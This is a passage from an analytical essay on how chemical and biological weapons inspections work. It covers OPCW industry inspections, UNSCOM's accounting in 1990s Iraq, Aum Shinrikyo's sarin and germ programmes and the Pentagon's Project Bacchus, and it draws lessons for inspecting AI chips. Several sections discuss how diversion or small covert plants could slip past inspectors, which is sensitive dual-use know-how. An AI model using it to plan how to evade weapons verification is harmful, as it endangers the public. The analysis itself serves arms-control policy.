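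The inspectors then use the plant's records to draw up a material balance, which compares what the plant acquired with what it used, destroyed or still holds. In a made-up example, a plant had 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol at the start of the year, bought 140 tonnes and has 9 tonnes left, so 143 tonnes went into production. It sold 600 tonnes of its product, and each tonne takes 230 kilograms of thiodiglycol. That accounts for 138 tonnes and leaves 5 tonnes missing. The inspectors may find from the waste records that the plant spoiled a few batches, or the meters may have been slightly off. An error of 1 percent in measuring 143 tonnes is more than a tonne, so a large plant can lose enough to interest a weapons maker without anyone being able to tell whether it was stolen.

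Inspectors at a Schedule 2 plant are also meant to take samples to check for listed chemicals that the plant has not declared, but they rarely do. The OPCW planned 200 industry inspections for 2025, and only six included sampling and analysis. Inspectors usually rely on what they see and on the company's paperwork.

Inspectors spend most of their time at the declared plant. If they ask to see another part of the site, the host must grant access under the agreement for that site or, if there is none, under the rules of managed access. The host can hide sensitive papers and equipment, let inspectors pick a few rooms at random instead of showing them all, and insist that any analysis reveal only whether listed chemicals are present.

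After the inspection, the team reviews its preliminary findings with the managers and officials. It completes a factual report within ten days, and the government may add comments. The inspectors do not declare a state in violation of the treaty. If something remains unexplained, the OPCW's director-general asks the government for clarification. If the government does not give a satisfactory answer, the director-general informs the Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states. Most inspections do not lead to this. Britain received five routine inspections in 2025, and the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero reports that all of them finished without unresolved issues.

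### How often the inspectors come

By the end of August 2025 the OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries. The annual number fell during the COVID-19 pandemic and has been recovering since. A budget decision by the OPCW (2025) provides for 210 inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027, the target that members set in 2014. It allots about €33 million of the €83 million total for 2026 to verification. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, reports that the organisation has roughly 100 inspectors and loses experience because of a seven-year limit on employment.

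Inspectors visit some kinds of plant much more often than others. According to Britain's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, nine or ten British organisations a year declared Schedule 2 activities from 2021 to 2025, and the OPCW made six Schedule 2 inspections. At that rate, each organisation could expect one about every eight years. Between 66 and 73 organisations a year declared other chemical production, and they received 16 inspections in total, or one per organisation every 22 years. Some organisations have several sites, so the wait for a given site may be longer.

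The worldwide rate is probably no higher. If there were still about 5,500 of these other facilities, as in 2000, and the OPCW spent all 241 of its 2027 inspections on them, each would get an inspection about every 23 years. But some inspections have to go to plants that handle listed chemicals.

Coverage has nevertheless improved. In 2024, Britain alone had six inspections of such facilities, as many as the OPCW had planned worldwide in 2000.

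### Why companies agreed

Chemical companies had their own reasons to want a chemical weapons ban with inspections, which would set honest companies apart from those that supplied weapons programs. In the 1980s Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians, after buying precursors and equipment abroad. The American company Alcolac pleaded guilty in 1989 to illegal exports of thiodiglycol. That year it also emerged that a West German firm, Imhausen-Chemie, had helped Libya build a poison gas plant at Rabta.

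Domestic regulation also helped, as Vaynman and Volpe argue. Plants that already showed their records to environmental and workplace safety inspectors had staff who knew how to handle an inspection, and international inspectors could use those records to answer many of their questions. But negotiators still had to decide what international inspectors would see and who else would learn what they saw.

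Chemical companies helped work out how inspections would be done. From 1988, more than a dozen governments held trial inspections at plants on their own territory, with the owners' cooperation. The trials showed both sides, for example, whether a plant could account for its raw materials without disclosing the temperatures and catalysts that made its process profitable. In September 1989, the Australian government brought officials from more than 60 countries to Canberra to meet representatives of the chemical industry, who declared their support for a ban and offered to help the negotiators. Industry associations from the United States, Europe and Japan kept advising the negotiators until the treaty was finished in 1992.

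Their influence is easy to see in the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. Inspectors concentrate on the declared plant, examine the reactors from outside, and leave after four days unless the host agrees to an extension. Other member states can ask the OPCW for a list of Schedule 2 sites with their addresses, main activities and chemicals, but the list leaves out production capacities and the quantities each site makes or uses. The negotiators had already addressed the worry about plant capacity that Mahley raised in 2001.

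The treaty also penalized countries that stayed out, by requiring member countries to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with them three years after it came into force. When the US Senate debated ratification in 1997, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, warned that rejection could cost its members as much as $600 million a year in exports. By then, regulation and trial inspections had made the industry willing to tolerate foreign inspectors in its plants, and the threat to exports gave it a reason to lobby for the treaty.

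### Plants that can switch products

Many makers of pesticides, dyes and drug ingredients work in batches. They fill a reactor, run the reaction, clean the vessel, and may make something else in it the following week. A government must state whether each declared Schedule 2 plant is dedicated to its chemical or multipurpose. But inspectors who spend four days there can establish, at best, what the plant has been making, not what it will make after they leave.

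The other production facilities are a bigger worry. Some are flexible batch plants with corrosion-resistant equipment, which a government could convert to weapons work more easily than a typical Schedule 3 plant that makes one bulk chemical around the clock. Inspectors also visit them least in proportion to their number. At the British rate of one inspection in 22 years, the chance that a visit would coincide with a secret two-month production run is less than 1 percent, and the operators would have five days' warning. Inspectors who came later might still find traces in the waste or the accounts, depending on how well the operators had cleaned up, but no published figure shows how likely that is.

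### Chemicals that are not on the lists

Soviet chemists developed the nerve agents known as Novichok in the 1970s and 1980s, and a former member of the programme, Vil Mirzayanov, revealed its existence in the early 1990s. For more than 25 years the schedules did not list these agents. In March 2018, someone used a Novichok agent to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after spraying herself from a perfume bottle that contained the agent.

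In November 2019 the members added the Novichok family and another group of nerve agents to Schedule 1, the first amendment to the lists since the treaty came into force. The change took effect in June 2020. Less than three months later, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia. Laboratories working for the OPCW found a nerve agent in his blood and urine that resembled the newly listed ones but was not on the list.

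The ban covers any toxic chemical that someone produces or uses to harm people, whether or not it is on the lists. The OPCW's director-general repeated this in March 2026, after five European governments had concluded that Navalny, who died in a Russian prison in 2024, was poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a frog. He said it made no difference whether the toxin's origin was biological or synthetic (*Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026). Routine inspections, however, depend heavily on the lists, and epibatidine is not on any of them. Researchers had tried it as a painkiller and given up because it was too toxic, so there was no commercial production for a company to declare or for inspectors to visit.

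Adding chemicals to the lists would close only part of this gap. Once a chemical is in Schedule 1, governments have to license its use and report transfers, and laboratories have a reason to prepare tests for it. But a state that makes a few grams for a murder will not declare the work, and civilian laboratories that produce less than 100 grams a year are exempt from declaring it.

Technology may be widening the gap. In November 2025 the OPCW director-general warned that producers could now make fentanyl and similar opioids faster, more cheaply and more easily, and he called this a threat to the verification regime. He also noted that states must declare their riot control agents, such as tear gas, but need not accept regular inspections of them. The OPCW therefore cannot check that only police use them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, by contrast, write that the inspection procedures of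 1997 largely still work because chemical weapons have not fundamentally changed. This is fair for the mustard gas and nerve agents that armies used to stockpile by the tonne, but the procedures were already a poor fit in 1997 for tiny quantities like those used in the recent poisonings.

### The inspection nobody has requested

The treaty relies on challenge inspections to reach the sites that declarations leave out, and a suspected state has no right to refuse one. The Executive Council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters majority, or 31 of its 41 members. Under the draft biological protocol, a simple majority could have blocked an investigation. Yet by October 2025 no state had requested a challenge inspection, and the OPCW had only held practice exercises.

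Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute this restraint to governments' reluctance to accuse a state protected by a great power. A great power could not gather the 31 votes needed to block an inspection by itself, so it must deter accusers mainly through its ability to retaliate in other areas. The accuser may also have to reveal secret intelligence to make its case, and if the inspectors find nothing, the suspect can claim to be innocent. American law allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds, which leaves the United States badly placed to insist on one abroad.

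States have preferred milder procedures. In 2025 Benin, Chad and Mauritania used the treaty's clarification process to question Sudan about alleged chemical attacks. Britain invited OPCW experts to help identify chemicals on its territory in 2018, and Ukraine later did the same. The invited experts can establish which chemical someone used, but the invitation does not give them access to the laboratory that made it.

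Even a successful request for an inspection might come too late for a small site. The suspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands, and can then take up to 108 hours to let the inspectors inside the perimeter. In the meantime, the inspectors can check trucks leaving the site, but they may not search people or private cars. Five days is too short to dismantle a factory and remove every trace of it, but a few people could clear out a laboratory in an afternoon.

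### Factories and laboratories

No publicly known routine inspection has caught a state diverting chemicals from a declared industrial plant. This might mean that inspections deter diversion, that no state wanted to try it, or that inspectors missed it. The case that inspectors would notice a large diversion therefore rests on how the system works. A government that removed tens of tonnes would need false accounts that matched the plant's purchases, sales and waste, and the trade figures of foreign suppliers. Many employees would know or suspect. The plant would have to look normal to a team that might arrive at two days' notice. A government that wanted a battlefield stockpile would have good reason to work outside its declared plants. Syria, for example, left much of its programme out of its declaration.

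Mahley's argument raised the question of whether a site is suspicious just because it is undeclared, and the same question arises when work is hidden elsewhere. In chemistry, the answer depends on the site's size. A plant that processes 20 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year must be declared, so a spy or satellite analyst who finds an undeclared one has found a violation before anyone takes a sample. Countless laboratories that work with a few grams of unlisted chemicals are undeclared and have nothing to hide, so being undeclared does not make such a laboratory suspicious. Between these extremes are workshops large enough to supply a terrorist attack, such as the plant where the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo made sarin, but too small for the routine system to cover.

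## Iraq, 1991–1998: one inspectorate, two weapons programmes

Iraq in the 1990s is closer to a controlled test than a comparison of the chemical and biological treaties, because one inspectorate investigated both kinds of weapons programme in the same state at the same time. The treaties differ in their politics, timing and industries, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the technology.

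After an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in early 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq had to declare everything it had, the new United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) would verify the declarations, and Iraq would then destroy the weapons under supervision. UNSCOM could inspect any site, declared or not, and from August 1991 it also had a right to immediate access to records. It later installed cameras, flew surveillance aircraft and stationed inspectors in Baghdad, who usually arrived at biological sites without notice. These powers were far greater than those of the OPCW's inspectors. An embargo on Iraqi oil also gave the government a strong reason to cooperate.

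### Muthanna

Iraq admitted in April 1991 that it had chemical weapons. It said it had made all its chemical agents at the Muthanna State Establishment, a desert complex north-west of Baghdad. The site had plants for mustard gas, tabun and sarin, a workshop for aerial bombs and a station for filling them, so its purpose was obvious and the inspectors could start counting almost at once.

By 1994 Iraq had destroyed most of the weapons it had presented. Workers at the Muthanna complex broke down the tabun and sarin in one of its plants, then destroyed the plant. By 1997 UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 filled and empty munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agents and over 3,000 tonnes of precursors. These totals come from UNSCOM's closing accounts in *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999).

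Iraq's figures for its chemical agents nearly balance. It declared that it had made 3,859 tonnes, put 3,315 tonnes into weapons and thrown away about 130, which leaves 414. It declared 412.5 tonnes still in bulk storage in January 1991, and UNSCOM saw 411 of them destroyed. But UNSCOM could verify only the last part of this account, because it lacked evidence of what Iraq had bought, produced and fired before 1988. The precursors balance less well. By Iraq's own figures, production should have left 5,650 tonnes unused, but Iraq declared only 3,915. It attributed the 1,735-tonne difference to incomplete records, leaks and spills.

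The most serious gap concerned VX, a nerve agent deadlier than sarin. In March 1995 Iraq declared that it had worked on VX only in the laboratory, from April 1987 to September 1988, and had then given up. That August, UNSCOM learned from newly obtained Iraqi documents that the work had begun by May 1985 and continued until December 1990. UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995) concluded that Iraq had produced VX on an industrial scale. Iraq now admitted making 65 tonnes of a precursor used only for VX, enough for about 90 tonnes of the agent. It had enough of two other precursors for more than 400 tonnes. Iraq eventually declared 3.9 tonnes of finished VX.

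In June 1995, two months before the documents turned up, UNSCOM chairman Rolf Ekéus told the Security Council that most of the necessary work on chemical weapons was complete.

### Al Hakam

Iraq's first declarations, in April and May 1991, listed no biological facilities. In August it admitted to research on biological agents at Salman Pak, near Baghdad, but said the work had never gone beyond the laboratory. It gave the first biological inspection team about 70 unopened vials from foreign culture collections, including the bacteria that cause anthrax and botulism. By then, Iraqi staff had spent the summer removing evidence from the sites involved, according to *The destruction, removal or rendering harmless of proscribed items and materials* (2003), a history by UNMOVIC, the UN body that replaced UNSCOM.

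The main site was Al Hakam, which Iraq had built in 1988 to develop, produce and store biological agents. Iraq equipped the plant with nine large fermenters from a state veterinary laboratory. It later said that Al Hakam had produced about 6,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin, which causes paralysis, and 8,425 litres of concentrated anthrax in 1990 alone. When UNSCOM first inspected the plant in 1991, Iraq was using the same equipment to produce, or try to produce, yeast for animal feed, and other equipment to make a bacterial insecticide. The inspectors noticed that the plant could have military uses but found no conclusive evidence of military use. Al Hakam operated as a civilian factory until 1995 and expanded during that time.

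Iraq filled its munitions at Muthanna, which helped conceal the purpose of Al Hakam. In Zelicoff's account, filling was the only step that distinguished weapons work from vaccine production, and an inspector could have searched every building at Al Hakam without finding it.

Iraq also converted a real foot-and-mouth disease vaccine factory at Daura. Between November 1990 and 15 January 1991, it used six fermenters there to make about 5,400 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin. It then returned the plant to the agriculture ministry, and UNSCOM found no trace of the weapons work on its first visit.

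CBW Events, citing a former UNSCOM official, describes an internal report from a 1994 inspection. The report said the Daura plant could not produce biological weapons and ruled out their production at Al Hakam. It infuriated some members of the inspection team and UNSCOM's biological weapons analysts. The report was wrong about both plants, even though the team had visited the right buildings and examined the right equipment.

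### Forty tonnes of growth medium

Evidence from Iraq's purchases exposed the programme. Bacteria need a growth medium, a mixture of nutrients such as milk protein and yeast extract, which they use up as they multiply. Iraq had found most of its large fermenters at home, but it had to buy the medium from foreign companies, which kept records.

In autumn 1994 UNSCOM reviewed everything it knew about Iraqi biology and tried to draw up a material balance for the equipment and growth medium. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war, the review made UNSCOM more suspicious of Al Hakam. The Middle East Policy Council reports that UNSCOM found that Iraq had imported 39 tons of medium, in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, which Iraq said were for diagnosing hospital patients. But hospital laboratories use medium by the gram, and it spoils if it gets damp, so they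 have little use for a 100-kilogram drum. UNSCOM concluded that Iraq's small civilian biotechnology sector could not have needed that much either.

Iraq had prepared its explanation in June 1991, before the first biological inspectors arrived. It transferred growth medium from Al Hakam to Kimadia, the state company that distributed medical supplies. Officials then drew up papers to show that the medium already used for weapons had gone to hospitals in outlying regions. They chose regions where there had been riots so that nobody could trace it. This story accounted for the missing medium but gave no reason for Iraq to have bought so much.

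By mid-1995 about 17 tonnes of the material were in question, according to Down To Earth's *Unveiling the horrors* (1995). UNSCOM had told the Security Council in April that Iraq could not account for it. UNSCOM said the only possible conclusion was that there was a high risk Iraq had bought the material for prohibited purposes and used some of it for them. The Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000* records that Ekéus later credited this report to UNSCOM's scientists, including the British microbiologist David Kelly.

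On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk at Al Hakam, but it denied putting them into weapons. On 7 August General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and former head of the weapons programmes, left Baghdad for Jordan. The Iraqi government blamed him for hiding information and invited Ekéus back. On 17 August it withdrew the biological declaration it had submitted less than two weeks earlier and admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. Three days later, an UNSCOM team was taken to a farm said to belong to Kamel's family where, according to the IAEA, it found more than a hundred metal trunks and boxes of documents and other materials. The documents came to over a million pages, but only about 200 of them concerned biology.

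Iraq had thus admitted producing biological agents five weeks before Kamel defected. The missing growth medium was enough to end Iraq's denial of production, but inspectors could not tell from it what Iraq had done with the agents. They learned of the bombs and warheads only after the defection.

By the autumn Iraq had declared about 19,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin, 8,500 litres of anthrax and 2,200 litres of aflatoxin, a fungal poison that causes liver cancer. UNSCOM supervised the demolition of Al Hakam in 1996, five years after first inspecting it.

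### Accounts that never closed

Iraq's later declarations included a full account of the growth medium. The table gives Iraq's figures, in kilograms, for the four main ingredients, followed by UNSCOM's minimum estimate of how much was missing.

| Ingredient | Acquired | Used for weapons agents | Lost or wasted | Left in 1991 | Missing (UNSCOM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casein (milk protein) | 17,554 | 7,074 | 145 | 10,335 | 460 |
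| Thioglycollate broth | 6,036 | 4,130 | 58 | 1,848 | 80 |
| Yeast extract | 7,070 | 1,964 | 15 | 5,090 | 520 |
| Peptone (digested protein) | 1,500 | 45 | 705 | 750 | 1,100 |

Iraq's figures balance almost to the kilogram, which is suspicious because real factories spill material and lose records. Iraq acknowledged that it had calculated the amounts of medium used from its own estimates of production. It said that thieves had taken most of the lost peptone from a school where staff had stored it during the war. UNSCOM believed that the school had never held any medium, and that Iraq had chosen the figure for the theft to make the account balance. UNSCOM also knew of at least 600 kilograms of imported medium that Iraq had not declared.

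UNSCOM calculated that the missing 520 kilograms of yeast extract, which would fit in a van, was enough for 26,000 litres of anthrax, three times what Iraq had declared. Iraq would also have needed the other ingredients and enough time on its fermenters. UNSCOM checked the fermenters and did not believe Iraq's claim that they had stood idle for long periods, including some after a general had ordered maximum production. Based on the equipment and the growth medium together, UNSCOM thought Iraq could have made at least twice the declared amount of botulinum toxin and three times the declared amount of anthrax.

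Inspectors cannot tell from the quantity of growth medium which organism it was used to grow. UNSCOM associated the peptone with the bacteria that cause gas gangrene, because Iraq's weapons programme appeared to have used it for nothing else. A former member of the programme later told the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, that the programme had used about 550 kilograms of the "lost" peptone to make undeclared anthrax. This is one person's recollection, but it fits UNSCOM's doubts about the theft. Accounting for the medium also could not establish what had happened to the seed stock. Iraq said it had sterilised its working cultures by the end of 1990, but UNMOVIC could not confirm this.

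UNSCOM eventually declined to present an overall material balance for the biological programme, because it had no firm figures for either side of the balance. The chemical account was better but also had large gaps. Foreign suppliers had not provided the information needed to verify purchases of several thousand tonnes of precursors. Iraq said it had lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard gas, and claimed the gas would have deteriorated long ago. In 1998 UNSCOM tested a dozen similar shells from a former storage site and found that the mustard was still 94 to 97 percent pure. That July an inspector found an Iraqi document on the use of chemical bombs in the 1980s. According to the document, Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer bombs than it had declared, so about 6,000 more might have remained. Iraqi officials took the document from the inspector and refused to return it.

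In both fields, UNSCOM was most confident about what Iraq had handed over for destruction. It was much less sure about the weapons and materials Iraq said it had secretly destroyed in the summer of 1991. Inspectors dug up fragments of bombs and warheads and tested the soil at dump sites, but they could rarely use this evidence to estimate reliably how much had been destroyed.

The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, and the UN did not send others until November 2002. In the meantime, some governments treated material that UNSCOM could not account for as weapons that Iraq probably still had. After the invasion, searchers found some old chemical shells but no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. Inspectors had missed a real biological programme for four years, and gaps in their accounts, which mostly reflected poor records, later contributed to a false alarm.

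### How fair is the comparison?

Iraq declared most of its chemical programme and hid the biological one, so the months it took to uncover the first and the years it took to uncover the second are not a fair comparison of chemistry and biology. Iraq had little to gain by denying that it had chemical weapons after using them against Iran, but nobody had caught it using biological weapons. UNMOVIC's *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* (2005) describes the biological programme as the most covert of Iraq's unconventional weapons programmes and much smaller than the chemical one. UNMOVIC put its probable cost at tens of millions of dollars, compared with hundreds of millions for chemical weapons.

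VX is a fairer comparison with the biological programme because Iraq tried to hide both, and inspectors did no better at uncovering the VX work. Iraq had made the agent at Muthanna, where UNSCOM supervised destruction work for years, yet the scale of the VX work came out only in August 1995, some weeks after the admission about Al Hakam. In December 1995, UNSCOM (1995) told the Security Council that the disclosures on biology and VX had confirmed what it had long believed.

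The two programmes still differed physically. Iraq said its chemical programme made or bought some 20,000 tonnes of key precursors, while the biological programme imported about 40 tonnes of growth medium, leaving roughly 500 times less material to notice. Inspectors also had to consider a wider range of places when looking for biological weapons. In 1995 UNSCOM was monitoring 79 biological sites, including 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies. It had surveyed about as many chemical sites and research institutes, but dairies were not considered likely places to find nerve agent.

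The biological case shows that even a living weapon can leave something for inspectors to count. But UNSCOM took three years to start counting seriously, and it depended on foreign suppliers, near-unlimited access and the embargo. In June 1995 UNSCOM (1995) reported that Iraq was offering to resolve the biological questions only after UNSCOM had agreed to close all the others. Iraq's admission in July was part of its effort to get the embargo lifted, but the immediate effect was the opposite. Aita (1995), in *Iraqi Biological Arms Program Sets Back Lifting of Sanctions*, reported that the Security Council had apparently put off any thought of easing the embargo. An ordinary treaty inspectorate could make the same calculations, but it would have no comparable way to make a government respond.

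The method also works less well once a government knows about it. The Iraq Survey Group learned that during the 1990s Iraqi scientists had tried to make growth medium from local ingredients to get around the sanctions. It found no direct evidence that they had used this medium to grow anthrax after 1991. But when a country makes its own medium, inspectors have no foreign supplier's records to check.

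## How small a hidden weapons plant can be: Aum Shinrikyo and Project Bacchus

Minimum covert size is that of the smallest hidden installation that could produce a significant prohibited result. Inspectors can concentrate on factories if the smallest useful plant is as big as a factory, but no inspectorate could visit enough places if it fits in a garage. For AI, the equivalent would be the smallest hidden stock of chips that could train a dangerous model.

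How small a hidden weapons plant can be depends on what the weapon is for. Zanders (1999), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, separates the use of any poison or germ for murder or sabotage from the use of agents that armies selected for war. Murder takes very little, as when the Bulgarian secret police killed the exiled writer Georgi Markov in 1978 with a single pellet of the toxin ricin. Making hundreds of people ill can take little more. In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh sickened 751 people in The Dalles, Oregon, by contaminating restaurant food with salmonella, hoping to keep voters at home during a county election. Treaty inspectors could not expect to find work on this scale.

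An army needs far more material, and of a higher standard. Zanders explains that a military agent must last for long periods in storage, survive dispersal and be safe enough for soldiers to handle. Governments also have to test it and load it into munitions. A group that plans to use its weapon soon can ignore some of these requirements, which is one reason Zanders expects terrorists' agents to be well below military quality.

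A group that wants to kill hundreds or thousands of people falls between the murderer and the army in scale. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo is the most useful case because it tried to make both chemical and biological weapons, with the same leaders and money.

### The sarin plant

Aum grew out of a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first predicted an apocalypse and later decided to bring it about. Olson's *Aum Shinrikyo* (1999) reports that one of the sect's leaders put its net worth in March 1995 at about $1.5 billion.

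The sect built its sarin plant in Satyan 7, a supposed shrine to the Hindu god Shiva at its compound near Mount Fuji. Sect engineers designed the plant and bought first-rate equipment for it on the open market. Crime Library's *False Prophet*, a popular true-crime account, puts the cost at $10 million, though this figure is only a rough guide. Bleek says about a dozen members of Asahara's inner circle personally carried out the sect's crimes, and that ordinary followers helped run its weapons facilities, probably often without knowing what they were making.

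Japan Today's *How close did the Aum cult come to getting a nuclear bomb?* (2025) reports that Asahara allegedly wanted 70 tonnes of sarin. Estimates of the plant's capacity vary enormously. Crime Library puts it at 17.6 pints at a time or two tons a day, but making two tons would take about 200 batches of that size a day. Olson's estimate of thousands of kilograms a year is more plausible. At five tonnes a year, for example, the sect would have needed 14 years to reach its target and more than 700 to match Iraq's declared output of chemical agents.

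The plant never got that far. Japan's Ministry of Justice's *Other Violent Incidents*, which summarises the crimes Asahara was convicted of, describes it as "nearly completed" between November 1993 and late December 1994, though the sect had loaded raw materials and begun to operate it. Olson says an accident shut it down in the summer of 1994, and that the sect then tried and failed to recruit Russian chemical weapons engineers. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts*, blame the sect's engineering failures on fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and a capricious leadership. A better-run group might have finished the plant. But the sect's chemists already knew how to make sarin in smaller quantities, and they still could not get a factory to work.

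### What the neighbours noticed

On 27 June 1994 members of the sect released sarin in Matsumoto to stop three judges from ruling against them in a land dispute. Eight people died, by the Ministry of Justice's count. Suspicion first fell on a local man who kept chemicals at home.

Twelve days later, a strong, strange smell spread over the dairy farms around the compound and reportedly killed vegetation. Police came but did not pursue the matter after the sect refused to let them in. The leak still alarmed the sect, which is thought to have responded by destroying the truck it had used in Matsumoto. This account comes from the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), in a statement by congressional staff who had travelled to Tokyo.

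On 1 January 1995 the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported that police had found traces of sarin's breakdown products in soil near the compound. The sect then got rid of most of its remaining chemicals and disguised the plant.

Aum was still able to attack in March 1995, when Asahara, expecting a police raid, approved the release of sarin in the Tokyo subway. Sect members hurriedly made a small batch in a laboratory, and on 20 March five of them carried about a litre each onto the trains. Thirteen people died. The Ministry of Justice counts more than 5,800 injured, based on the number who received compensation, while Olson counts just under 3,800, of whom nearly 1,000 needed hospital treatment.

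Chemical weapons experts told the Senate staff that tens of thousands could have died if the sarin and the means of spreading it had been better. They were guessing, and they assumed a quality that Zanders thought terrorists would find hard to achieve. Even so, about five litres of poor sarin, less than 1/500,000 of the amount of chemical agent Iraq declared, overwhelmed parts of Tokyo.

The Tokyo attack therefore gives two very different minimum sizes for a chemical weapons plant. The sect's plan for 70 tonnes required a dedicated building, large stocks of chemicals and a process that leaked. The attack itself required only a laboratory, and nobody has reported any outward sign of the work there. When police seized the chemicals left at the compound, Asahara said they were for legitimate manufacturing. Experts consulted by the Senate staff found this unbelievable, given the uses he claimed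 for them. A stock sufficient for only five litres would have been easier to explain.

Japan later declared the sect's facilities to the OPCW, which inspected them and confirmed their destruction, according to *OPCW Confirms Destruction of Terrorist Chemical Weapons Facilities*. The police had found the plant before the inspectors arrived.

### Hundreds of tonnes of harmless liquid

Aum's biological programme began earlier and produced far more material. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) reconstructs it partly from interviews with sect members, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, reports its estimate that the sect made about 450 tonnes of liquid meant to contain botulinum toxin. In 1990 members sprayed it from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the Japanese parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody fell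 ill, and the authorities did not notice. One member reportedly slipped into a tank of the liquid, nearly drowned and showed no symptoms afterwards.

In 1993 the sect tried again with anthrax. It made 10 to 20 tonnes of slurry and sprayed some of it from the roof of its building in a residential part of Tokyo. About 100 people complained about the fumes, according to the Senate staff. Police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack nearly two years later. Bleek thinks the attacks most likely failed because the sect never had a harmful strain of either organism.

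The sect's biological work was easier to hide than its sarin plant, but the comparison makes biological weapons seem easier to hide than they are. The sect could spill and spray its product without consequences because the product did not work. Bleek thinks members would almost certainly have exposed themselves if they had succeeded in growing a dangerous strain, and a cluster of sick followers or neighbours would have been hard to explain. Preventing such exposure would have taken better equipment and better-trained people.

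Police interest slowed Aum's programmes more than anyone outside realised. In the autumn of 1990, officers arrested three Aum leaders for fraud in a land purchase. The police did not know that the sect was making weapons, but the sect thought a raid would follow and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that Danzig's team found law enforcement "remarkably lax" but its occasional interventions very disruptive. A small site is easy to hide and to abandon, and a nervous group may abandon it several times. Police interest does not help much against a government's programme, because a government has no reason to fear its own police.

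Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, thought chemistry was the easier route for terrorists. He said a trained chemist can largely follow a recipe, but growing bacteria takes hands-on experience. Aum's chief biologist had trained as a virologist and lacked that experience. His colleagues also exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, so the leadership had little idea what was failing.

### Project Bacchus

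Project Bacchus (officially BACHUS, for Biotechnology Activity Characterization by Unconventional Signatures) was a Pentagon simulation of a secret germ weapons programme run by a hostile state or a terrorist group. *Nevada Test Site*, a page by the research group GlobalSecurity, dates the project's start to 1997. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon body formed in 1998, ran it in a small abandoned building in a closed part of the Nevada Test Site, where the United States used to test nuclear weapons.

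AlterNet's *A Visit to a Government Germ Factory* (2001) places Project Bacchus in Building 12-7, about 100 miles north of Las Vegas, from 1998 to 2000. The team used inexpensive commercial equipment to grow a harmless organism with properties similar to anthrax. Officials told AlterNet that they had made nothing lethal and had not intended to disperse what they grew.

The *New York Times* reporters Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad gave the fullest public account of Project Bacchus in their book *Germs* (2001). They put its cost at about $1.6 million and its output at roughly a kilogram of powder. The team bought what it needed from ordinary suppliers without drawing the authorities' attention.

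Inspectors can learn the most from the purchases. UNSCOM uncovered Iraq's programme at Al Hakam by asking why the country had imported 39 tonnes of growth medium. Making a kilogram of product takes too little material to raise that question, so customs records that can reveal a military programme can completely miss a plant of this size.

It is less clear whether anyone could have detected the building from outside. The project was meant to record the "signatures" in its name, which are physical signs of an activity such as heat, waste, power use or traffic. The Pentagon has not published the measurements, so outsiders cannot tell whether a better sensor would have helped. It might have if the signs were too faint to detect, but not if they were too similar to those of a brewery or a research laboratory.

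The test was also easier than running a real secret weapons plant. It took place on a closed military reservation, with no neighbours to complain about smells. The team did not have to obtain a dangerous strain, protect itself from infection, fill a weapon or worry about arrest. Bacchus showed that a small group with a modest budget could buy and run the equipment unnoticed, but not that the same group could have made a weapon.

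### From a kilogram to an arsenal

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress on scientific questions until 1995, compared the two fields in *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993). The foreword says that control depends on how hard the weapons are to make and how easy the programmes are to detect, and the OTA considered biology harder to control on both counts. It estimated that a large biological arsenal might cost less than $10 million, while a chemical arsenal of hundreds of tonnes would probably cost tens of millions. By UNMOVIC's estimates, Iraq's actual programmes cost more, but the ratio between them was similar.

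The OTA's comparison also suggested that chemical weapons production gives inspectors more signs to detect. Making chemical agents in military quantities involves bulk deliveries, hazardous waste and chemical residues that can persist on equipment and in the surroundings. None of these signs is conclusive, since pesticide plants produce similar ones, but together they give an analyst some evidence. The OTA warned that modern equipment allowed biological agents to be produced in smaller and less conspicuous buildings than before, and that a few kilograms of agent could be militarily significant.

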